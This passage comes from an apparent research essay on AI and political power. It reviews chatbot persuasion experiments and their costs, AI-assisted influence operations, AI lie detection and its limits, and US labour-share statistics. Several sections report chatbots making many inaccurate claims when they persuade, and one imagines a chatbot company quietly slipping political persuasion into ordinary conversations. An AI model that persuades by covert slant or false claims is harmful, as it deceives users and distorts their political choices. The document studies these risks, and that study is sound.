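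Personalisation, meaning the use of arguments fitted to what a campaign knows about each voter, made little difference in the larger trials, although many people had worried about it most. Telling the models about a participant's views, age, party and other details added 0.4 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for worry. It found that in online debates, the model did better than human opponents when it had a few personal details about the person it was debating.

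Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to use facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values had a smaller effect than simply telling models to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

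But the extra claims were often wrong. An automated fact-checker, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested against professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts, and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

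The falsehoods seem to be mostly a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence has to start "grasping at straws". A campaign could therefore spread a lot of false information unintentionally, just by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

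### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

People may be harder to persuade about a candidate than about planning law. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a 2025 commentary in the same journal, Vargiu and Nai put the average effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later.

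People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved the most. Polskie Radio reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. It says these effects were about four times as large as those of video ads in earlier experiments. Rand called the American result "not a huge effect".

The effects were larger in national elections in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (2,100), where chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. According to Rand, about one in ten respondents in those countries reported a changed voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). The largest shift came among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most of them had probably heard much less about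 psychedelics than Americans had heard about Trump. If so, chatbots matter less in the contests that get the most attention than in local elections and referendums.

In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. An open attempt at persuasion can put people on their guard, so a hidden one might work better. But these participants had also agreed to listen, which may have made them easier to persuade than other voters.

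### Newer models and professional persuaders

Two experiments by the same research group suggest that chatbots have become more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models from Anthropic were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) then tested seven newer models from four companies on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees of state residents by 20 percentage points, while an ad raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted the views of about 14% of people, compared with about 6% for an ad from the earlier study.

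However, the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, with a median of 614 words compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier study, so longer conversations could explain part of the gain. xAI's Grok 4 allows a rough comparison because it was tested in both rounds of the 2026 work. In the first round, Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded 19% to 25% more people than Grok 4 did, and GPT-4.1 persuaded about as many as Grok 4. In the second, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 58% more people than Grok 4, and GPT-5 persuaded 32% more. Newer models probably persuade better, but the margins of error are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

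Chen and colleagues also found that using facts isn't always the best approach. An instruction to use information, copied word for word from the British trials, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11, so each new model may need its own tests.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the persuasiveness of AI with that of 56 competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person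 or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

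So AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. AI is therefore less certain to win a spoken argument on a doorstep, where it could not deliver 300 words at once. This explanation also fits the earlier finding about accuracy, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. A campaign would therefore do best to have its conversations shortly before the election. A government that wants lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated chats accumulate or people get tired of them.

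### Getting people to act

Campaigns also need their supporters to turn up. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

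The chatbots that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mostly among those who did not. Most trials measure only opinions, so they may miss how well a chatbot could get people who already agree to act.

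The results for donations were similar. Participants in the contest with the canvassers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21p. The canvassers raised it by 7p, even though their firm had spent seven years fundraising for that charity. But neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later, and a signature or a few pence is a small commitment.

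### What it costs to change a mind

Chen and colleagues used real advertisements to estimate the cost per persuaded voter. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat about politics with an AI system, and 55 people did. Each conversation therefore cost $3.63 in advertising, plus about $0.05 to run the model. In their trial, an effect of about 5 percentage points remained after a month, so they assumed that one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change. Each persuaded voter then costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site lowered it to $48.

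Attention accounts for 99% of the $3.68, so a model that cost nothing to run would lower the price per persuaded voter only from $74 to $73. A more persuasive model would lower it by more. If the newer chatbots' effect of 20 points faded at the same rate as the older effect of 13, nearly 8 points would remain after a month and the price would be about $47.

Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video ads cost $100 per person persuaded, which makes chatbots look cheaper. A YouTube ad costs about $0.05 per view at election-year prices, and in the trial a video had the same lasting effect as a chat, 5 points. But people in a trial have to watch, and most viewers at home do not pay much attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive outside the trial. The median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, because field experiments often find tiny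 effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They made no such reduction for chatbots, and acknowledged that this could overstate what chatbots achieve.

| Share of the trial effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter, video ad | Cost per persuaded voter, chat recruited through ads |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison compares the lowest cost for ads with the highest cost for chats. With the median expert's answer, ads cost $7, which is still only about a seventh of the lowest cost for chats, $48 for people recruited through a survey site. People who choose to start a conversation probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to begin, so it would be unfair to apply the same reduction to both. But a chat costs 74 times as much as an ad view, so to match an ad that keeps 14% of its effect, it would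 have to change the minds of about half the participants for at least a month. On this evidence, a campaign that has to buy its audience could get most of what chatbots offer more cheaply from ads.

Chats are also hard to scale. About 8,300 people saw the ad that offered a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Those votes could decide a close state if the voters all lived there, but not if they were spread across the country.

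### AI in the 2026 midterms

In January, voters in one of the highest-stakes US Senate races of 2026 began seeing official campaign ads made fully or mostly with AI, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. By June, attack ads that showed candidates in invented situations were "everywhere", according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), and disclosure was largely voluntary. More than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

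The Wesleyan Media Project reported in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that ad spending for the election cycle was already close to $2 billion in late May. That total covers ads of every kind. Even a precise figure for AI ads would show only that campaigns use AI, not that it wins votes, because campaigns might otherwise have spent the same money on ordinary ads. If, for example, an AI-generated ad cost $1,000 to make and a filmed one cost $50,000, a campaign would save money with the AI version even if it were no more persuasive, or slightly less. Checking whether the candidates with the most AI ads won wouldn't help either, because money flows to close races and to candidates who were already strong. A campaign could test whether AI ads are more persuasive by showing an AI ad to one randomly chosen group of voters and a filmed ad to another.

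The ads may even harm the candidates who pay for them. FiftyPlusOne points to growing evidence of this and cites the criticism Andrew Cuomo received for AI-generated ads about Zohran Mamdani in New York's mayoral race. The chatbot trials provide little evidence on this question, since a fake video and a fact-filled conversation work in very different ways.

KSL reports that candidates have also begun to use AI for personalised outreach to voters. Some reportedly let it hold two-way conversations by text message, which is much closer to what the trials measured. A campaign that already has a voter's phone number also pays far less to get their attention than one that advertises for people to chat with. If enough of those voters reply, the $74 could fall substantially.

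### Covert influence operations

Governments that secretly try to sway foreign elections also struggle to find an audience. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write posts and comments more cheaply. It rated their impact on a scale from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2, meaning that they posted on several platforms but found hardly any audience in real communities.

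Experts told PolitiFact that laws and company rules helped limit the harm from AI in the 2024 US election. Meta required advertisers to disclose AI use in political ads, and OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services. Such rules are less effective against an operation that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers.

Since then, covert operations have reportedly started to use AI for conversations as well as posts, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse as one source. If they have, evidence from 2024 may understate the risk, because chats persuade better than single messages and staff no longer have to write each reply. Counting fake accounts or messages would still measure only an operation's effort. Investigators need to know how many real people answered to judge its reach, and they would also need a comparison group to judge its effect.

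### Captive audiences and rival campaigns

The 2026 results are a serious reason for alarm, because a chatbot can out-argue a world-champion debater in writing and can do so in millions of conversations at once. The usual reply is that trial participants are paid to listen, while in ordinary life people ignore most political messages. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid offer in Chen's Meta ads had even a short conversation, which supports this reply.

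But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs such a chatbot does not have to pay for their attention. If it slipped persuasion into those conversations, it would pay only the $0.05 for running the model, or $1 per persuaded voter at the effect Chen and colleagues assumed. A government that could give the company orders would pay the same. Slanted answers might persuade less than open argument, and users who noticed might leave, so $1 is a low estimate. Even so, AI seems to cut the cost of persuasion most for those who already have an audience.

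Another reply is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. The candidate trials give this some support, because chatbots moved people in both directions. If two parties reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, both spend money and the result stays about the same. The campaigns don't cancel out if one side has much more money, or if a developer lets its model argue for only one side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when every campaign has equal access to the models, the companies that supply them could gain power. In a country where the government controls the network, there may be no rival campaign.

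Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still present two months later. Ethan Porter, a researcher at George Washington University, told Scientific American that facts "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion" even when they contradict what people believe. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that chatbots can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

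In the trials with debaters and canvassers, people were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Whether persuasive chatbots leave voters better or worse informed will therefore depend mostly on the people who train and instruct them.

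## Experiments on detecting lies

Unaided people are only slightly better than chance at telling when somebody is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, since people tend to believe what others tell them.

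Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than students. Confident people were no more accurate than less confident people.

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars show few signs. Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and found more support for the second. Teaching people which signs to look for would help less than getting liars and honest people to behave more differently, for instance by changing how an interviewer asks questions. Machines might still beat people, because they can measure things people can't see and combine many weak signs.

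### Sweat, eye movements and brain activity

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. An examiner, or now often a computer program, compares a person's reactions to different questions, on the theory that lying produces a stronger reaction. But fear of not being believed can also make the heart race, as *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* points out, so a nervous honest person can fail and a calm liar can pass.

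The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the standard review of the evidence. The experiments it covers had a median score of 0.86 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person's. It differs from the percentage of people the test classifies correctly, which depends on how suspicious a chart must look before the examiner fails someone. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an index of 0.86 that catches 80% of liars also fails about 25% of honest people. With a stricter threshold that fails only 1% of honest people, it catches about 21% of liars.

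The government had asked mainly about screening employees, and the National Research Council called the evidence for that use "scanty and scientifically weak". Screening questions are often vague. If an examiner asks about mishandling secrets, an employee who once took a document home by mistake may not know whether answering "no" is a lie.

The concealed information test avoids this problem by looking for recognition instead of lying. If a thief stole a gold ring, an examiner might show a suspect pictures of earrings, a necklace, the ring and a brooch. Only someone who knows about the theft should react differently to the ring. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 39 people, 20 of whom had stolen exam questions from a lecturer's office in a staged crime. Software that analysed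 eye movements classified 94.9% of the participants correctly. A polygraph expert classified 88.2% correctly after excluding five inconclusive recordings, or 77% (30 out of 39) if those are counted as failures.

Nobody in this experiment faced a penalty for being caught, and every "thief" had handled the critical objects minutes earlier. The method also needs details that only a guilty person would recognise. It could help to solve a burglary, where a picture of the stolen item can be shown among others, but it can't show whether an official is loyal, because a general question about loyalty provides no such detail to test.

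Researchers can also use brain scans to look for recognition, or for signs of conflict, on the theory that a liar must suppress the true answer. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions*, an experiment with 32 people, used light to measure activity in brain regions involved in suppressing responses. The scans could identify people who lied infrequently but not those who lied often, perhaps because lying takes less effort with practice. People can also defeat a scanner on purpose. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to identify everyone who was concealing their date of birth, but their success rate fell to 33% when participants secretly moved a finger or toe at certain moments.

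### The wording of a statement

Text is much cheaper to collect than brain scans. Researchers gather statements they believe to be true or false, turn each into numbers, such as how many details or pronouns it contains, and train a program to separate the two groups. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this work and found an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 programs. When trained people score statements by hand, accuracy reaches 70% to 71%.

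More advanced software has hardly raised this figure. Language models trained further on examples of lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical methods, while large language models, which researchers mostly prompted for a verdict, were 1.2 points less accurate. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average when researchers tested a program on a different set of statements from the one it was trained on. In some cases it fell to chance, for example when a program trained on false opinions was tested on false intentions.

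Loconte and colleagues stopped searching for studies in March 2025, so they missed most work on recent models. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge 700 statements from hotel reviews, trials, interviews about cheating and descriptions of friends. The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average.

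Markowitz and Levine also told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs let them look up passages from the academic literature on it. The passages made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory changed accuracy by at most eight points, but it greatly changed how often the models called statements true. They called 88% of statements true when given a theory that people are honest by default, and only 32% when given a theory that honest people supply details others can check. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore make such a detector label many more statements as lies with little change in its accuracy.

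### Faces and voices

Programs that analyse video measure things like blinking, gaze, head movements and the pitch of the voice. They can do well on the kind of recording they were trained on. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained a program on a combination of video, sound and transcripts. It classified 83% of 121 clips from court cases correctly, but a version trained on videos of people describing friends and people they disliked classified only 60% correctly.

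Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, organised a contest to find lie-detection programs that would work in new settings. Teams trained their programs on recordings from courtrooms, laboratories and an American talk show, then used them to classify clips from elsewhere. The best of 18 teams got 71% right. Its program described facial movements in words and used a language model to look for mental strain and suppressed emotion. The next two teams got only about 57%, so the winner's result needs to be confirmed on other recordings.

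General-purpose AI models have done worse with video and sound. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine ran 12 experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and its best result was 57.7%. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that in one of these experiments the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. If half the speakers had been lying, it would have been right 53% of the time. A company could still advertise such a program by citing only the share of lies it catches.

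### Finding out who really lied

All of these results depend on researchers knowing which statements were lies (the ground truth). Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements that somebody could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video the researchers had also seen. More often, researchers told participants to lie and assumed that they did. But people who make up a story often build it from things that happened to them. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a perfect detector would score 90%, and one that is actually right 80% of the time would score 74%.

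Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. The court clips are labelled by the outcome of the case, so a guilty defendant's statements count as lies and those of people later cleared count as true. But courts make mistakes, and guilty people say many true things. The clips include famous trials, such as Jodi Arias's, and people the Innocence Project helped to free. A program might learn to recognise how exonerated prisoners talk, and a language model's training data might include the verdicts. GPT-4o classified 80% of these transcripts correctly but only 56% of the descriptions of friends and enemies, which have more dependable labels.

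A popular collection of hotel reviews has a similar flaw. The genuine reviews come from travel websites, while paid workers wrote the false ones. A program that was 92% accurate on them may have learned to tell holidaymakers from paid writers.

Real lies with high stakes are the hardest to study. Researchers can check what a student says about a staged theft, but they can't threaten the student with prison. A murder suspect could face prison, but often nobody else knows what happened. Fear might make real liars easier to catch, but innocent suspects would be afraid too.

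### Ten liars among ten thousand people

Screening usually means looking for a few liars among many honest people. Suppose 10 people out of 10,000 are spies who deny it, and a test is right about 90% of liars and 90% of honest people. It flags 9 of the 10 spies, but also 999 of the 9,990 honest people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are spies.

| Accuracy for liars and honest people | Liars found | Honest people flagged | Flagged people who lied |
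|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% | 7 | 2,557 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The first row uses the average accuracy that Loconte and colleagues found for text. If half of the people tested were lying, as in most experiments, 90% of the people flagged by the 90% accurate test would be liars. The same test could therefore be far more useful to a detective with two suspects than to a ministry screening all its staff.

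A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. Of the 1,008 people the 90% test flagged, the second would flag 8 liars and 100 honest people. But someone whose heart races under questioning will probably react the same way next time. Investigators could instead use the first result to decide whom to look into, since it narrows the search from 10,000 people to about 1,000. The harm to the 999 honest people flagged depends on whether the authorities treat a failed test as a reason to investigate or as proof of lying.

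When lies are rare, some programs are less accurate than simply assuming that every statement is true. In the data that Loconte and colleagues pooled, programs averaged 83.6% accuracy when nine statements in ten belonged to the same group. Giving every statement the more common label would have been right 90% of the time.

### What people do with a detector's verdict

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested whether a detector makes people readier to accuse. They first had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a language model to tell them apart. It was right 67% of the time, recognising 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths.

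Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and accusing a writer put that writer's bonus at risk. The judges knew that half the statements were lies, but those without the detector accused only 19% of writers. The rate rose to 30% when everyone saw the detector's verdict, and to 32% when judges could buy it for £0.05.

Accusation rates and accuracy together give the number of right and wrong accusations.

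| Out of 100 statements, 50 of them lies | Liars accused | Honest writers accused |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 8 | 11 |
| Everyone sees its verdict | 18 | 12 |
| Judges can buy its verdict | 16 | 15 |

When everyone saw the verdict, the number of liars caught more than doubled and honest writers were hardly worse off. That is better than the rise in accusations suggests, but it depends on half of the statements being lies. When the verdict was for sale, honest writers did worse. Only about a third of judges asked for it, but those who got it followed 85% of "lie" verdicts, compared with 40% among judges who saw the verdict without asking.

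The judges who bought the detector's verdict don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. In another group, von Schenk and colleagues let judges request the verdict and then withheld it. Those who had asked for it accused 28% of writers of lying and those who hadn't accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. The greater risk may therefore come from people who choose to consult a detector and then trust it, as most agencies that buy one would.

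### Airports, borders and workplaces

Governments have funded lie detection that had not been shown to work. The US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on training airport staff to spot terrorists using a list of 94 signs, including fleeting facial expressions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) reports that the programme led to racial profiling and that there is no evidence such training works.

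The European Union paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and tested an automated interviewer on volunteers at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated guard's questions in front of a webcam, and software looked for signs of lying in small facial movements. In an early test with 32 people, the software was right about three quarters of the time. At that rate, about 250 of every 1,000 honest travellers would fail. A reporter from The Intercept who tried it in 2019 answered 16 questions truthfully, and the software marked four of them as false. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, but judges let the EU withhold much of the technical material to protect commercial interests.

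The EU's AI Act classes AI polygraphs as high-risk, but does not ban them, when police, border or asylum authorities use them. Suppliers must document and test them, and a person must be able to oversee them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for such uses to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data such as a face or voice, so it would not cover an employer's software that looks for dishonesty in written job applications.

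In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests or punishing workers who refuse them. It exempts governments, some security and drug companies, and certain investigations of theft. The law covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any "similar device" that yields an opinion about someone's honesty, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot that interviews job applicants is such a device.

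The exemption for governments matters most for political power. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, describes slides showing that by July the US Department of Defense had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After questions from a reporter, the agency that vets people for security clearances said its new polygraph project uses no large language models and doesn't analyse faces or voices. The agency did not address other models in the slides, which scan speech and writing for patterns of deception.

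### Whether there is a reliable sign to find

Many researchers doubt that better AI will solve the problem, because lying may leave no dependable trace. The same words, "I was at home on Friday", can be a lie from one person and the truth from another. Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible behavioural signs in 2003 and found most unrelated to lying. Very different methods of analysing statements have all levelled off at 70% to 75% accuracy, as one would expect if the statements contain no more information. Any sign that a detector did find would become less useful once liars could practise against the detector at home.

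Loconte and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose training one large model on all the available collections of lies, in many languages, so that it has to learn signs of lying that hold across topics. Most programs so far have learned from a single small collection, often of fake reviews, so the ceiling on accuracy could partly reflect poor data. But they also found in their review that 25 years of better software had made little difference, which is a reason for doubt.

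More data about each person may help more than data about more people. In *Lie detection and language models*, the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026) used the videos of people describing friends and enemies, on which human judges were right 51.8% of the time. The blogger fed the transcripts to a small language model and trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model computed internally as it read them. The classifier was right about 74.8% of statements. When it had to pick the lie from a pair of statements by the same speaker, it was right 87.4% of the time, and 94.3% when it also had the speaker's other two statements, already marked true or false. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, was right on 69.2% of the pairs when the blogger asked it directly.

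The blogger calls the 94.3% provisional and doesn't think the method detects lying. False praise and false criticism showed different patterns, so the classifier was probably picking up whether speakers liked the person they were describing. It would not help check a factual claim, such as where someone was on Friday. But a government looking for disloyal officials may only want to know how they feel about their leader, and it could have years of their messages to compare. The result comes from 79 speakers with nothing at stake and is far from a working loyalty test, but it is a stronger reason for concern than the poor scores of chatbots judging strangers.

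AI could also expose lies by checking claims against records, without analysing the speaker. Markowitz and Levine describe evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception, and most experiments allow neither. Software that searched phone records and camera footage could check someone's claim to have been at home on Friday. Cheaper surveillance would make such checks cheaper, but they work only for facts that leave a record, not for intentions.

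An inaccurate lie detector can still be powerful because it can make people confess. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector* notes that the polygraph gets hardened criminals to confess, although a child can learn to beat it. People who believe the machine will catch them may admit what they did before it has measured anything. CBS News reported that Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the National Research Council's committee, warned that faith in the polygraph went beyond the evidence and could lead agencies to neglect other safeguards. People could put the same faith in an AI detector, particularly if its owner kept the error rate secret. Even officials who knew how often it was wrong would have reason to fear it if failing a test could end their careers, and they might avoid saying or doing anything that could get them tested.

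## What pay, jobs and productivity figures show so far

Researchers can test persuasion and lie detection on volunteers, but to study the labour share and economic growth they have to rely on statistics about whole economies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 53.0% of what American businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The figure is preliminary, and the bureau plans to publish a revision on 8 December.

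Labour's share of US income was 66.2% at the end of 1960 (chart in Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%, so most of the fall happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The fall is also small compared with those in the economic models. In the invented country, a strike by a tenth of the workforce would cost the ruler $12 billion at a labour share of 60%, $10.6 billion at 53% and $2 billion at 10%.

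### How the bureau calculates the share

The bureau adds up wages, benefits and employers' payroll taxes and divides the total by the value of output. It leaves out government, nonprofit organisations, households and farms, so the figure covers about 76% of the economy.

Self-employment makes the labour share harder to measure, because nobody records how much of a plumber's income is pay for work and how much is profit on the van and tools. The bureau assumes that self-employed people's hourly pay for work is the same as that of employees in their sector. Suppose a sector produces $10,000 a day. Its employees earn $4,800 for 120 hours, or $40 an hour, and its self-employed people make $1,200 in 15 hours. The bureau counts 15 × $40, or $600, of the self-employed income as pay, which gives a labour share of 54%. The share would be 60% if all self-employed income counted as pay, and 48% if none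 did.

Pay in company shares causes a similar problem. Statisticians generally count it as wages when employees receive the shares or use their options, which can be years after they did the work. Any later rise in the share price is a capital gain. A founder who takes a tiny salary and gets rich from shares therefore adds very little to the labour share.

The bureau doesn't subtract output that only replaces worn-out equipment, which neither workers nor owners can spend, when it calculates labour's share. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays workers 55 and loses 15 to wear and tear. If it later produces 100 again but pays workers 53 and loses 18, the published share falls from 55% to 53%, while workers' share of what remains after replacement stays at about 65%. This difference matters more as companies spend heavily on AI chips, which lose their value quickly.

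A broader measure is lower still. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. The United States is on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure doesn't count any self-employment income as pay, so the gap between 53.0% and 49.6% doesn't show a further fall.

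Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline in labour's share of income. But a downward trend remains after adjusting for those changes, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

Small changes in labour's share from one quarter to the next mean little, because the bureau keeps revising its data. It first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, and newspapers reported that as the record low. The indexes in the November release imply about 53.4% for the same quarter.

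Workers in the rest of the world have lost less. In 2024 the International Labour Organization estimated that labour's share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004. It fell by 0.6 points between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed flat, so chatbots had no visible effect on it in their first two years. The economists Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton had earlier found that the share has been fairly stable in most advanced economies other than the United States, if housing and self-employment are treated the same way in every country. That suggests the causes are specific to America, or at least stronger there.

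### Prices have outrun pay

The labour share equals hourly pay divided by the value of what a worker produces in an hour, which is productivity times the price of output. It falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. The bureau's figures make it possible to see which of these changed. (The labour shares for 2024 and 2025 in this table follow from its indexes.)

| Year to the third quarter of | Hourly pay | Productivity | Prices of business output | Labour share |
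|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up 4.2% | up 2.7% | up 2.7% | from 54.5% to 53.9% |
| 2026 | up 4.5% | up 2.1% | up 4.1% | from 53.9% to 53.0% |

As the labour share fell faster, productivity growth slowed and prices rose faster. If AI were letting firms produce much more with the same staff, productivity growth should have sped up. Oil may explain some of this. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, describes the inflation of spring and summer 2026 as driven by oil, and a higher oil price raises an oil company's income even if it pays its staff no more.

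AI could still have contributed by making workers more reluctant to ask for raises that kept up with prices. The table doesn't rule that out, but it is evidence against the simplest explanation, that machines suddenly took over a lot of work. Consumer prices rose less than the prices of business output, so the average worker's hourly pay bought 1.0% more than a year earlier.

### What the New York Fed found

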